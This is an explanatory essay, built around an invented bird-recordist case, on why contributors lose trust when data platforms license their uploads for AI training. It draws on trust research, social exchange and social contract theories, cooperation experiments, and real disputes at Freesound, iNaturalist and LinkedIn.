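# Why contributors lose trust in data platforms that put their data to uses they did not agree to

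## Contributors, data platforms and what trust between them means

Many websites and databases consist largely of material that people contribute for little or no pay, such as photographs, sound recordings, answers to technical questions, career profiles and health records. The organisations that hold this material sometimes sell it or pass it on for purposes the contributors did not have in mind, of which training AI models is now the most disputed. Some contributors accept the new use, but others protest, contribute less or leave, and researchers have tried to explain why.

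This invented case serves as the example throughout. Joan records birds before work and has posted 200 recordings to a free website over nine years. She labels each one with the species, place and date, and other members correct her when she mistakes a marsh warbler for a reed warbler. The small company that runs the site describes the collection on its sign-up page as a resource for birdwatchers and researchers. Joan then reads in a newsletter that the company has licensed the whole archive to a firm that builds AI models. The company did not ask her, although the terms she accepted when she signed up allow the deal.

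Joan is a *contributor*, a person who supplies content or data to a platform, usually unpaid. The company that runs the site is a *data platform*, an organisation that collects, stores and passes on what contributors supply. Its deal with the AI firm is a *secondary use*, a use of data for a purpose other than the one people gave it for. Contributors may welcome some secondary uses, and those on the same site can disagree about which. In a forum thread that Freesound (2024) opened on generative AI, a nature recordist with more than 7,500 uploads hoped that an open-source birdsong tool would use all of them, while another member wanted no part in AI at all.

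### Three kinds of platform

Freesound, a sound-sharing site that a research group runs at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, is a *non-profit commons*. So is Xeno-canto, the real site closest to Joan's, which belongs to a Dutch foundation. People who post to a commons generally expect strangers to reuse their work, but they may still care a good deal about who reuses it. In June 2025 iNaturalist, a non-profit on which more than 3.7 million people log sightings of wild organisms, accepted $1.5 million from Google's philanthropic arm to build generative AI tools for identifying species. According to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*, users objected to the environmental cost, the risk of false identifications and the possible devaluing of expert taxonomists. Some said they would delete their accounts. iNaturalist assured users that Google would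 get no special access to their data, but this did not satisfy everyone.

Joan's site is a different kind, a *commercial site built on unpaid work*. Lee's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *The commercialization of volunteer contributions in digital platforms*, describes the people who sustain such sites as neither employees nor passive users. They do regular, skilled work with no contract and no clear economic incentive. These sites can sell for large sums. AOL bought the Huffington Post, which had relied on unpaid writers, for $315 million in 2011, and the investment group Prosus bought Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, for $1.8 billion in 2021. Lee sees an apparent paradox in volunteers giving their time to a profit-seeking company and then reacting badly when it makes money from what they gave.

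A *custodian of personal data*, such as a hospital or the professional network LinkedIn, holds records about the contributors themselves. People hand over these records mostly to get something else, such as treatment or a job. Other kinds of platform can hold personal data too. iNaturalist automatically stores the date, time and location of each sighting, and Joan's 200 recordings would let a stranger work out where she tends to be at dawn.

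The data on all three kinds of platform became more valuable once AI developers wanted it. An old post used to earn a site money only when somebody viewed it. Developers want the entire archive, including recordings that nobody has played for years, because a model learns from the number and variety of its examples. Examples that a person has already labelled correctly are especially useful, and Joan's recordings come with species names that other birders have checked. The wildlife-sound model in *MetaPerch* (2026) learned from 1.55 million recordings, more than 18,000 hours of audio, from Xeno-canto, iNaturalist and other collections. Rare species and thinly recorded regions remain hard for it, so a single clear recording of a scarce bird may be very valuable to a developer even if few people play it. Text archives have become more valuable too. According to *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler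 and colleagues, 2026), the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow supplies about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used collection for training language models.

### Four forms of permission

Joan posted most of her recordings before anyone wanted them for this purpose. What the company may do with them depends heavily on the permission she gave at the time. Permissions differ in who has to act and in how much a single agreement covers.

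*Terms of service* are the contract that a person accepts by using a site. The operator writes them, and they can be very broad. Under the *Terms of Service* of Rainforest Connection, a conservation group, anyone who uploads audio to its platform gives the group, its affiliates and the outside parties it has enlisted to develop machine-learning models a perpetual, irrevocable right to use and adapt the material without payment. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which runs the bird-sighting database eBird, has narrower terms. Contributors keep the copyright in their photos and sounds, and the Lab may use them only for its research and educational mission. It may pass them to outsiders only for non-commercial use, unless the contributor has chosen a different licence. However, the Lab reserves the right to change these terms at any time, and it treats continued submission as acceptance.

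A platform's terms can be treated as consent to things few users would imagine. Wachs and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen questions on Stack Overflow to see whether encouragement kept people posting. The 22,856 users in their final sample did not know they were in an experiment. A university ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers relied on the site's terms for consent.

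With an *open licence*, the contributor gives permission to everybody at once. The best-known licences come from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. Its CC0 tool waives copyright altogether, CC BY requires credit, and CC BY-NC also rules out commercial use. A developer who wants openly licensed material does not need an agreement with the platform. *SEABAD* (2026), a dataset for training bird detectors, contains 50,000 three-second clips from Xeno-canto recordings, along with the licence details. Anyone who reuses the clips must follow those licences.

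How far such conditions bind an AI developer is unsettled. In 2024 the team at Freesound said that a developer should train on CC BY sounds only if it publishes a list of them, and should not train a commercial model on CC BY-NC sounds. They advised worried uploaders to choose CC BY-NC. Creative Commons, which wrote the licences, is doubtful about that advice. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) says that in many cases the conditions do not apply to AI training, since some countries' copyright law permits it whatever the licence, and that people often take the mere presence of a licence as permission. Its *CC License Guidance* adds that a stricter licence may hamper human reuse without preventing AI use, and that the only sure way to keep work out of AI is not to share it. On this view, a non-commercial licence might have stopped a company from putting Joan's wren in an advertisement but still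 left it free to train on the same file.

Freesound's *New “Generative AI preferences” panel* has since given uploaders four choices: no conditions beyond the licence, open-source models only, non-commercial open-source models only, or no generative AI. Developers who take data from the site can filter by these choices. Freesound's team acknowledges that the choices' legal force is unclear.

Under an *opt-out*, the platform goes ahead unless the contributor objects. In September 2024 it emerged that LinkedIn was training AI on members' posts by default and, as Fortune (2024) reported, without having told them. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in a 2025 update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), said that companies should put safeguards in place before training starts, including a clear and simple way to object. It welcomed LinkedIn's decision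 to make objecting easier and allow more time for it. TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to expand AI training on user profiles* quotes the notice that followed, which said that from 3 November 2025 the company would train on data from members in the EU and several other places on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent under European data protection law. Opting out stops LinkedIn from using data it collects afterwards, but data it gathered earlier stays in the training environment.

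Under a *specific opt-in*, the platform may not use a contributor's data until the contributor agrees to that particular use. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes such a setting, which is off by default. Creators choose which AI companies may train on their videos and can change their minds at any time. YouTube arranges no payment and states that it cannot control what a company does with the videos. Creators can also tick a box for "all third-party companies", including ones not yet on the list, which makes the opt-in less specific. Xeno-canto uses an opt-in for one purpose close to Joan's hobby. It shares records with GBIF, an international biodiversity database, only for recordists who have agreed (Xeno-canto, 2025). If Joan's site had worked this way, the company would have had to ask her before the deal.

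### What trust is

The company had Joan's permission in the sense that its terms covered the deal, but that does not mean it had her trust. The most influential definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as being willing to make yourself vulnerable to someone else because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Joan is vulnerable because she cannot easily take her recordings back once a model has learned from them. She cannot monitor the company's deals because she cannot inspect its contracts. Trust is the willingness to accept this vulnerability. It comes before the act of uploading and is distinct from it.

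A person's willingness depends partly on temperament, since some people trust strangers more readily than others do. It also depends on three qualities that they see in the other party, which Mayer and colleagues call ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence, here in keeping the files safe and the species names attached. Benevolence is how far Joan believes that the company wants to do good to her. Integrity is its adherence to principles that she finds acceptable, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. A company that always sells whatever it can sell is consistent, and Joan could predict its behaviour perfectly without wishing to depend on it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can foresee the punishment, so they keep the news to themselves.

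Their model concerns trust between two specific parties inside an organisation, so it has to be stretched somewhat to cover a website with thousands of users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers would accept talk of trusting an institution only where that trust shares important features with trust between people. That seems a reasonable condition here, because people at the company chose to sign the deal and could have refused. Trust also concerns particular things. Joan may trust the company to store her files but not to choose its customers.

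Joan relies on her alarm clock when she plans on its going off. If it fails, she is disappointed but not betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier used this contrast to distinguish trust from mere reliance, and argued that only those whose goodwill we count on can betray us. Her critics answer that we often trust strangers without supposing that they feel any goodwill towards us. Russell Hardin based trust instead on the other party's own interest in keeping the relationship going, which leads them to take our interests into account. His account fits a young website rather well, since the site needs uploads. It also implies that the reason to trust may weaken as the site succeeds, because a company that already has a large archive and a buyer for it needs Joan's next recording less than it needed her first. The objection to Hardin is that this kind of self-interest can make someone dependable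 without making them trustworthy.

*Resignation* can look like trust from outside. Joan might dislike the deal but carry on uploading because she thinks any other site would do the same. Mayer and colleagues observe that people may cooperate without trust if they lack alternatives.

Her continued use of the site therefore proves little by itself. Irlenbusch (2026) reaches the same conclusion about handing over data in general in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, because people do it under competitive pressure, without paying attention, or without understanding what will follow. Lee adds that people also stay because of what they would lose by leaving, such as the standing and contacts a volunteer has built up over years. Upload counts are the easiest thing to measure on a platform, but they measure cooperation, so a study of trust has to find out what the uploaders expected.

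### Three different expectations

Joan's expectations can be split into three parts. *Reliability* is the expectation that the platform will do what it said. *Fairness* is the expectation that it will share gains justly and reach decisions by a just process. *Mutual benefit* is the expectation that both contributors and the platform will gain from the arrangement. No one put a price on Joan's recordings, so her dealings with the site are a social exchange, in which people give in the hope of an unspecified return. Mutual benefit is therefore the loosest of her expectations.

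A company can fail any one of these expectations and meet the other two. Suppose the sign-up page had promised that the recordings would be used only for research. Members then approve the AI deal in a vote, and the company divides the fee among them in proportion to their uploads. Joan, who voted against, is better off and has had her say, but the company has broken its promise to her. Suppose instead that the company had announced from the start that it would license the archive to AI firms. It makes the deal in private, keeps several million pounds, and gives members a modest identification tool that Joan quite likes. It has kept its word and she has gained a little, but the split is still lopsided and nobody consulted her.

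Mutual benefit would fail alone if the company announced the policy in advance, held the vote and shared the fee evenly, but each share was only enough to buy a coffee. The AI firm's app would also identify birds so well that people stopped visiting the site, leaving no one to comment on Joan's recordings or correct her warbler identifications. She would be worse off than before, even though the company had been honest and fair.

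Real complaints tend to combine concerns about reliability, mutual benefit and fairness. When Freesound set out its position on AI in 2024, a member of almost 20 years replied that he had just deleted all his uploads. He wrote that he had posted sounds to share them with other people, not to help AI companies. That is close to a complaint about reliability, though Freesound had never promised to keep such companies out. He also thought that the site had failed to put its contributors' interests first and that generative AI did its users no good "in any way", which is a complaint about mutual benefit. Another commenter called his uploads an act of generosity that others were now exploiting, and objected that Freesound offered no way to refuse all AI training, so his complaint was mainly about fairness. Both men had judged that the other side had not kept its part, which researchers call a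 breach, and the first clearly showed the anger that they call violation.

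## The social-exchange account of why contributors give and stop giving

The man who deleted his sounds from Freesound after almost 20 years had no contract entitling him to anything from the site, and neither had ever paid the other. He still thought the site had let him down. Social exchange theory, which American sociologists and psychologists developed from the late 1950s, explains how people come to feel they are owed something when no return was agreed, and what they do when they don't get it.

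### Favours and what they oblige

In *Social Behavior as Exchange* (1958), the sociologist George Homans proposed that people trade help, approval and prestige on the same principles that govern a pigeon pecking a target for corn. A pigeon that gets corn for pecking will peck again. It pecks less if the corn stops, though it may take a long time to quit entirely, and it also pecks less once it has eaten enough or grown tired. Homans defined profit as reward minus cost, where cost includes whatever a person gives up by not doing something else, and suggested that behaviour changes most when profit is lowest.

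His best illustration was a study by Peter Blau of sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency. The agents had to write careful reports on firms and were often unsure of the rules. They disliked asking their supervisor, who rated them, so they asked one another. The adviser lost working time and gained respect, and the agent who asked had to admit that a colleague knew more. One or two able agents refused to help, and the rest did not much like them. Joan's site works in much the same way when an experienced birder spends ten minutes on a stranger's muffled warbler recording and gets a thank-you. Blau also noticed that each further request was a greater burden on a popular adviser and pleased them less. Joan's uploads might therefore slacken after nine years because one more thank-you means little to her, so if she posts less after the deal, we can't attribute the whole drop to the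 deal.

Social-exchange theory depends on the distinction Blau drew between economic and social exchange in *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964). A house buyer signs a contract that fixes exactly what each side will hand over, but social exchange leaves the return unspecified. Someone who gives a formal dinner expects a similar invitation back and would be annoyed to get only a quick lunch, but cannot bargain over the return. The host therefore has to trust the guests, whereas a bank that holds a mortgage hardly needs to trust the borrower. Blau thought this was why only social exchange tends to produce gratitude and a sense of personal obligation.

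Blau also explained how strangers come to trust each other. A worker helps a colleague once or twice. If the colleague never helps in return, the worker stops, having lost little. If the colleague does, the favours grow and so does the trust. Joan's nine years on the site seem to follow this pattern, from a first tentative recording to 200 careful ones. But while the worker can limit the loss by stopping, Joan cannot, because the company licensed everything she had ever posted. So although building trust gradually protects people in an office, it leaves long-standing contributors with the most to lose.

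Alvin Gouldner argued in 1960 that people return favours, even when no court would make them, because a moral norm requires it. Under this norm, people must help those who have helped them and must not injure them. The philosopher Marcel Hénaff notes that Gouldner thought the norm as universal as the ban on incest. Blau thought instead that people return favours because they want the favours to continue, and that the norm only strengthens this self-interested tendency. On Blau's view, as on Hardin's, the company has less reason to be considerate once it has a buyer for its archive, but if Gouldner is right, it owes Joan as much as before.

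### Returns from other members

Joan's recording of a wren may help a beginner who never thanks her, while a different member corrects Joan's next mistake. This is *generalised exchange*, in which the return comes from someone in the group other than the person who received the help (Davlembayeva and Alamanos, 2023, *Social Exchange Theory*). In *direct exchange*, the recipient returns the help. Blau described charity campaigns similarly, with donors who never meet the people they help and are rewarded by the approval of fellow donors.

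A commons works mostly by generalised exchange, and so does a commercial site like Joan's for its members. They add to a shared pool and draw on it, and the company looks after it. An AI firm that licenses the archive draws on the whole pool and may put nothing back for birders, while the company collects a fee. The Freesound member who said he had posted to share sounds with other people was making roughly this complaint. Joan can therefore lose trust in the company while still trusting the other members. If enough of them feel the same, they may prefer to move to another site together and carry on as before.

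### Who can afford to leave

Blau observed that the partner with fewer alternatives is usually the more committed one. Emerson developed a theory around this point in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He held that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person, and that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A (Pab = Dba). B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B becomes able to get it elsewhere. Emerson gave the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. When a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B, A slowly starts to get his way when he plays with B.

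Like the third child, the AI firm has made the company less dependent on Joan. Her dependence on the site has not changed, so the balance has shifted against her. It would shift back somewhat if the AI firm wanted new recordings every year.

Emerson identified the four ways in which a weaker party can restore the balance. Joan could come to care less about what the site provides. She could find the same thing elsewhere, perhaps on Xeno-canto. She could join with other contributors so that the company has nobody else to turn to, which is how Emerson understood trade unions. Or she could make the company want her contributions more. He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes their values until giving way no longer hurts. Joan might decide that the deal was harmless after all, which would leave the company just as free to make another.

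Emerson reasoned that the members a group values most depend on it least, provided that other groups would welcome them too, so they are the first to leave. Groups keep them by giving them status. For example, a site that makes a contributor its recognised authority on warblers gives her a status she would lose by leaving. The same reasoning suggests that a platform that angers its contributors will lose its best ones early, and it may be part of why professionals tend to react more strongly than amateurs.

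The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, whose work Davlembayeva and Alamanos summarise, argued that whether people stay in a relationship depends on whether it offers better rewards or lower costs than the alternatives. Whether they are satisfied is a separate question, which depends on what they have come to expect. A resigned contributor is dissatisfied but stays because they find every other site worse.

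### The argument and its premises

Applied to data platforms, the theory gives an argument with four premises:

1. Contributors give without a fixed price.
2. They expect some return.
3. When a platform sells their material, the sale shows that the return will not come or that the exchange is one-sided.
4. People who conclude this give less.

If all four hold, contributors will give less after a sale.

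It is largely true that contributors give without a price. Terms of service are a contract, but they spell out what the company may do with Joan's recordings and leave open what she will get for them. The claim fits custodians of personal data less well, since they provide a particular service in return. King's *Privacy, Disclosure, and Social Exchange Theory* (2018) argues that this is a social exchange too. King interviewed ten customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe and ten women who tracked their pregnancies with phone apps, then ran three online survey experiments about an imaginary fitness tracker. She concluded that imbalances of power, including whether people could get something similar elsewhere, can affect people's decisions to disclose. *Consumers’ willingness to disclose their personal data in e-commerce* (Degutis, Urbonavičius and colleagues, 2023) surveyed online shoppers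 and found that how far a shop seemed to reciprocate mattered more than the benefit shoppers saw in disclosing. Both studies rely on what people said about data they trade for a service, so they support the theory more for people who give data to custodians than for birdwatchers.

It is much more doubtful that contributors expect a return. Plenty of volunteers would say they never wanted one. Blau's definition of exchange leaves some of them out, since it covers only voluntary acts that people perform for the returns they expect from others, and excludes acts that simply follow a person's inner standards. By that definition, a birder who posts recordings because she thinks such records ought to be public is not exchanging anything. Gouldner later came to think that reciprocity could not hold a society together by itself. In an essay reprinted in a French journal as *Why Giving without Receiving?*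 (2008), he argued that every moral code also needs a norm of beneficence, which calls on people to help others because of their need, whatever they have done or could do in return. Economists add the "warm glow", the pleasure of giving for its own sake. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, points out that neither altruism nor the warm glow depends on how much other people cooperate.

One reply is to count pleasure and a clear conscience as returns. Homans did something similar when he reinterpreted an experiment on group discussion. Among people who disagreed strongly with the rest of their group, 44 per cent later moved towards its view if the experimenter had told the members they would like one another, and only 9 per cent if he had told them they would not. Those told they would not had little liking to gain by agreeing, but Homans could explain the full pattern of results only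 by adding a reward the experimenter had never mentioned, the satisfaction of sticking to one's own opinion. This motive is plausible, and it may well be what a member gains by leaving a site on principle. But Homans inferred it from the behaviour it was supposed to explain, and anyone who can add rewards at will can explain any behaviour. Davlembayeva and Alamanos acknowledge that the theory is general enough to explain almost any reasonable finding.

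A better reply relies on Gouldner's second demand, that people not injure those who have helped them. Joan may want nothing from the company and still expect it not to use her recordings against her or things she cares about, such as the forum or a rare bird's nest site. This version can be tested, because it predicts that volunteers who want no return will object to a sale that does harm and mostly tolerate one that does none.

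A sale is also less clear evidence for this argument than it seems. After the newsletter, other members will still correct Joan's warbler identifications, and her return could even rise if the company spends the fee on better search and storage. But the sale changes how her return compares with the company's. Homans noticed that factory workers who thought their job more responsible than another group's complained of getting the same pay. He concluded that people expect reward minus cost to be roughly equal between groups, a condition he called distributive justice. Joan puts in the same early mornings as before while the company's profit has jumped, so the exchange looks worse to her although she has lost nothing. This holds only if she compares herself with the company. A member who thinks of the company as a landlord would not expect a share of the fee, just as a tenant doesn't expect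 a share of the rent.

Blau gave a reason why the money might matter even to someone who does not want any of it. He thought that friends' favours roughly balance in the long run because a lasting imbalance makes people doubt whether the goodwill is mutual. On that view, the fee is evidence of how the company thinks of Joan, and she could draw a quite different conclusion from a modest sale that the company had discussed openly with its members.

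People who lose hope of a return do tend to give less, as the last premise holds, but they also respond in other ways. Blau imagined a man who repeatedly borrows his neighbour's tools and never does him a favour. The neighbour grows reluctant to lend, becomes less friendly, asks the man to pay in advance when they have the shared fence painted, and tells the rest of the street. Contributors can respond in closely similar ways, including by demanding money, though payment can crowd out the goodwill it is meant to replace. If contributors respond as Homans's pigeons did, their giving may decline gradually over months, which makes the decline hard to tie to a particular announcement.

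### When trusting is worth the risk

The theory so far explains the direction of the change but not why the same news makes one member leave and another shrug. The sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet. Let p be the chance that the other party proves trustworthy, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not. A person should place trust when

pG > (1 − p)L.

If the loss would be 6 and the gain 4, p has to be more than 0.6.

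Contributors need a slightly longer formula, because they get something out of uploading whatever the platform does, and because they could spend the time elsewhere. Suppose that Joan uploads her next recording if

w + pr − c − (1 − p)h ≥ A.

Here w is the enjoyment of recording and posting, r the return if the platform uses the recording as agreed, c the cost in time and effort, h the harm to her if the platform misuses the recording, and A the value of her best alternative. Solving for p gives the lowest level of trust at which she will still upload, (A + c + h − w) / (r + h). The values in the table are invented, and the first row is the baseline for the others.

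| Contributor | w | r | c | h | A | Lowest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Misuse would hurt twice as much | 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0.75 |
| No good alternative | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.3 |
| Expects no return | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Expects no return, indifferent to misuse | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | any |

Joan's threshold equals Coleman's because her enjoyment minus her cost happens to equal the value of her alternative, so those terms cancel. Suppose she used to think there was a 0.9 chance that the company would keep faith. Uploading was then worth 4 to her, compared with the 1 she could get elsewhere. If the newsletter lowers her estimate to 0.5, uploading is worth 0, and she stops.

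Doubling the harm raises the threshold to 0.75. A member whose recordings give away the site of a rare nest might face this greater harm. At a p of 0.7, she has already stopped uploading while Joan continues, although they trust the company equally. Similarly, a hospital needs more trust than a birdsong site to get the same cooperation, because misuse of patients' records can do more harm.

An alternative of −2 means that leaving would be worse for the member than doing nothing with her time, perhaps because she would lose her friends and her standing on the site. The threshold falls to 0.3, so she keeps uploading even when she thinks the company is more likely than not to misuse the recordings. A platform that makes leaving worse for its members can therefore keep uploads high even after a breach has destroyed most of their trust.

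The last two rows cover volunteers who expect nothing in return. A volunteer who stands to lose 6 needs to be certain that the company will not misuse her data. One who is indifferent to misuse will upload no matter what the company does, so the argument from social exchange does not apply to her. Among volunteers who do care about misuse, expecting no return can make them stricter, because they have no possible gain to set against the harm.

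The formula has three weaknesses. It treats enjoyment as fixed, though a birder who feels used may enjoy posting less. If w drops from 3 to 2, Joan's threshold rises to 0.7 even if her estimate of the company stays the same. The formula also covers only the next recording, not the decision whether to delete the 200 that the company has already licensed. Finally, anyone can pick values afterwards that fit whatever a member did. The formula explains a member's behavior only when a researcher measures part of it independently, for example by asking members before a deal how much they trust the company, or by counting the rival sites open to them.

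### How one group's withdrawal can spread

Joan's decision in the formula does not depend on what other members do, but an economic experiment in Zurich suggests that many people's decisions would. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens worth real money. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if they all kept everything. A student who kept everything while the other three gave everything ended with 44.

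Each student chose how many tokens to give and also filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three members of their group gave 0 on average, or 1, and so on up to 20. A die throw then selected one member of each group to give according to their table, while the other three gave the amount they had chosen outright. Both decisions could therefore cost real money. The students played only once and anonymously, so nobody could build a reputation or hope for a later favour.

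Half of the students, 22 of them, were conditional cooperators, meaning they gave more when others gave more. Only four of these matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Thirteen students, about 30 per cent, gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Another six matched the others up to about ten tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

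These results fit poorly with strict exchange theory. A student whose table counted always earned the most by giving nothing, and no one could return a kindness afterwards. Yet half the students gave if others gave. They were responding to what others had done rather than seeking a future return, which is closer to Gouldner's norm of reciprocity than to Blau's self-interest.

The pattern has held up well in replications. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 of them, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and again found that conditional cooperators were the most common type and that free riders were also common. According to FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, a Russian study found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types.

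Cooperation can decay without anyone doing wrong, because most conditional cooperators give a little less than they think others give. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 participants fill in the same kind of table and play ten rounds, with new groups each round. This time 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders. Contributions fell in all six sessions, and the researchers concluded from simulations that they would fall even in a group with no free riders. After each round, people moved their expectations only part of the way towards what others had just given.

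A breach speeds up this decay. Imagine that Joan's site has 100 members who each upload ten recordings a month, and that 20 of them stop in protest. The other 80 do not mind the deal, but each uploads as many recordings as the average member did the month before. In the month of the protest the average drops to 8, so the next month the 80 upload 8 each. That brings the average over all 100 members down to 6.4, and the month after that the 80 upload 6.4 each. By the third month after the protest they are uploading about five each, half of what they did before. They would get there sooner if they fell slightly short of the average, as most of the Zurich students did.

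This calculation assumes that members notice who has gone. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, participants learned their group's total after every round, but on a website twenty silent accounts are easy to miss. A member who compares herself only with people who are still posting sees an average of ten and keeps posting. Apart from the recordings they remove, farewell posts and mass deletions matter because they show everyone else that others have stopped. Some members may respond in the opposite way. The six Zurich students who gave less as others gave more would, over that range, have given more if the others had cut back. A birder like them might start uploading wren recordings because nobody else does any longer.

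## The social-contract account of which uses of data are legitimate

A member of Joan's site might gain from the AI deal and still think the company had no right to make it. Social exchange theory has difficulty explaining her objection, because her costs and returns have not got worse. Social contract theory explains it by holding that people hand over data under shared, mostly unwritten rules about who may use it and for what. In this theory, a company that breaks those rules wrongs them, whatever they get in return.

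### From junk mail to business ethics

Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau explained why people should obey a government by imagining that they had agreed to live under one. In a 1993 study of advertising by post, the marketing researchers George Milne and Mary Ellen Gordon applied this idea to personal data. They described an implied contract between consumers and marketers with four terms: how much mail arrives, how well it suits the recipient, what the recipient gets in return, and whether the recipient gave permission. They asked consumers to judge different combinations of these terms to work out how much each one mattered. The consumers wanted less mail and better targeting, and would not pay for more privacy.

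Mary Culnan and Robert Bies brought justice into the account in 2003. In their view, a shopper exchanges money for goods and personal information for better service. The shopper will keep giving information as long as the firm seems fair in what it gives, how it makes decisions and how it treats people. This view is still close to social exchange. It explains why a customer might feel cheated, but it doesn't settle what a firm may do with the information when neither side has mentioned how it will be used.

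Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee had already proposed a general way of settling such questions in business. Under their *integrative social contracts theory* (1994), communities make their own local rules, or microsocial contracts. A community can be a marriage, a work team, or a firm and its customers, provided that its members share tasks, values or goals and can set standards for one another. A local rule is authentic if most members approve of following it, disapprove of breaking it, and generally follow it themselves. Universal principles, called hypernorms, limit what a community may decide. People must also be able to consent to local rules, speak up against them and leave. In *Understanding Privacy Online*, the business ethicist Martin (2015) gives the example of a community that agrees to read the personal email of everyone of a particular race, which would not be a binding agreement.

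Suppose most birders on Joan's site think that members may download one another's recordings for study but not sell them, and behave accordingly. That rule is then authentic. It is also shared, whereas a psychological contract is one person's belief about what that person and an organisation owe each other. The company gave members no say in the deal. Joan can leave, but her right to exit is worth little if the company keeps her recordings.

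### Privacy contracts and contextual integrity

Martin applied the theory to privacy and argued that people keep a claim over information after they share it. This goes against two common views, that information is private only while nobody else can get at it, and that it is private only while the person controls it. Martin begins with an imaginary world of recluses who keep everything to themselves. Hardly anyone could bear to live like that, which is why solitary confinement is a punishment. So people tell different things to different people, and they develop rules about what information they share, who may have it and how they may use it. For example, it is reasonable to give a phone's location to an app that records cycling routes, but not to a torch app.

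A company can therefore break the contract by collecting new kinds of data, sharing data with new recipients or using it in new ways. When Facebook bought the fitness app Moves, it gained access to the data of people who had chosen Moves, not Facebook. Facebook also altered the news feeds of 700,000 people to see whether cheerful or gloomy posts would change what they wrote. It already held the posts legitimately, but its users had not expected to be subjects of an experiment. Joan's company changed both who received the data and how it was used.

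The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum reached a similar position in 2004. Her theory of *contextual integrity* holds that every social setting has norms about how information should flow, and that a flow respects privacy if it fits them. A description of a flow covers whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for a fee. A patient can tell a doctor about an illness without losing privacy, but the norms of medicine are broken if the same facts reach the patient's employer.

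The two theories lead to the same verdict in most cases, but for different reasons. Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as suspect, then asks whether the new flow of data serves the purposes of the setting and wider moral and political values. Martin asks whether the people affected could consent, object or leave, and what rules reasonable people would accept under those conditions. Martin thinks this protects contract theory from the charge of relativism, that whatever a group does becomes right by its own standards. Nissenbaum's appeal to purposes answers the same charge, so the advantage is smaller than it seems.

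The difference matters more when a new use is valuable but nobody asked for permission. If a model trained on data from Joan's site helped conservationists count rare warblers, Nissenbaum could well approve, because that is much of what the site is for. A contract theorist would still want to know why the company had not asked the contributors.

Both theories were developed for personal information. They apply directly to the record of Joan's movements at dawn, but only by analogy to her recording of a wren. The analogy is reasonable, since contributors do have rules about one another's work, such as crediting whoever made a recording. But nearly all the experiments concern personal information, so they are weaker evidence about recordings of birdsong.

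### An agreement that nobody signed

Applied to data platforms, the account makes four claims:

1. People hand over data under shared norms.
2. The norms limit who may use the data and for what.
3. A use outside those limits is a wrong, even where the terms of service permit it.
4. The wrong gives people a reason to withdraw.

Nobody on Joan's site ever met to agree on norms, and critics of social contracts have long objected that an imaginary agreement binds nobody. Ronald Dworkin wrote in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Someone who would have sold a painting for £100 on Monday, if asked, doesn't have to sell it for that price on Tuesday after learning what it is worth. David Hume argued in 1748 that people don't consent to a government merely by staying in the country, just as a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority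 by declining to jump into the sea. His argument also counts against platforms that treat continued use as acceptance of new terms.

A contract theorist can answer that the norms on a site are real even if the contract is a metaphor. Birders credit and correct one another and complain about bad behavior, and newcomers soon learn what others will tolerate. Klitgaard and Fessler (2026) found some support for such tacit rules outside digital communications. In two American studies, of 425 and 120 people, participants judged privacy in made-up situations partly by whether someone had acquired the information on purpose. Klitgaard and Fessler suggest that people may hold unstated assumptions about how information spreads.

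Martin also uses hypothetical contracts, and here the reply is weaker. One test Martin suggests is whether Facebook's users would expect the company to use their browsing histories for targeted advertising. But people can expect a use without accepting it. A cynical member of Joan's site might have been sure that the company would one day sell the archive. If expectations alone determined which uses were legitimate, a company could make almost any use legitimate by continuing it until nobody was surprised. Donaldson and Dunfee's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what members approve of.

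### Norms that members dispute

Approval of a norm is easier to establish in a marriage than among thousands of strangers. If a norm is authentic only when a majority approves of it, a community as divided over AI as Freesound's may have no authentic norm about it, in which case the company cannot have broken one. The contract theorist's best reply is that when members disagree, the company has even more reason to ask them before it acts.

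Norms also change. A rule that members adopted only once AI training became an issue can hardly have been a condition of Joan's first upload. But an old rule can cover a new case. If birders posted recordings on the understanding that people would listen to and learn from them, they may reasonably say that selling the whole archive to a developer was never part of it. Martin thinks the parties have to keep renegotiating as technology changes. On that view, members may well move towards accepting AI, but the company can't act as if they already have.

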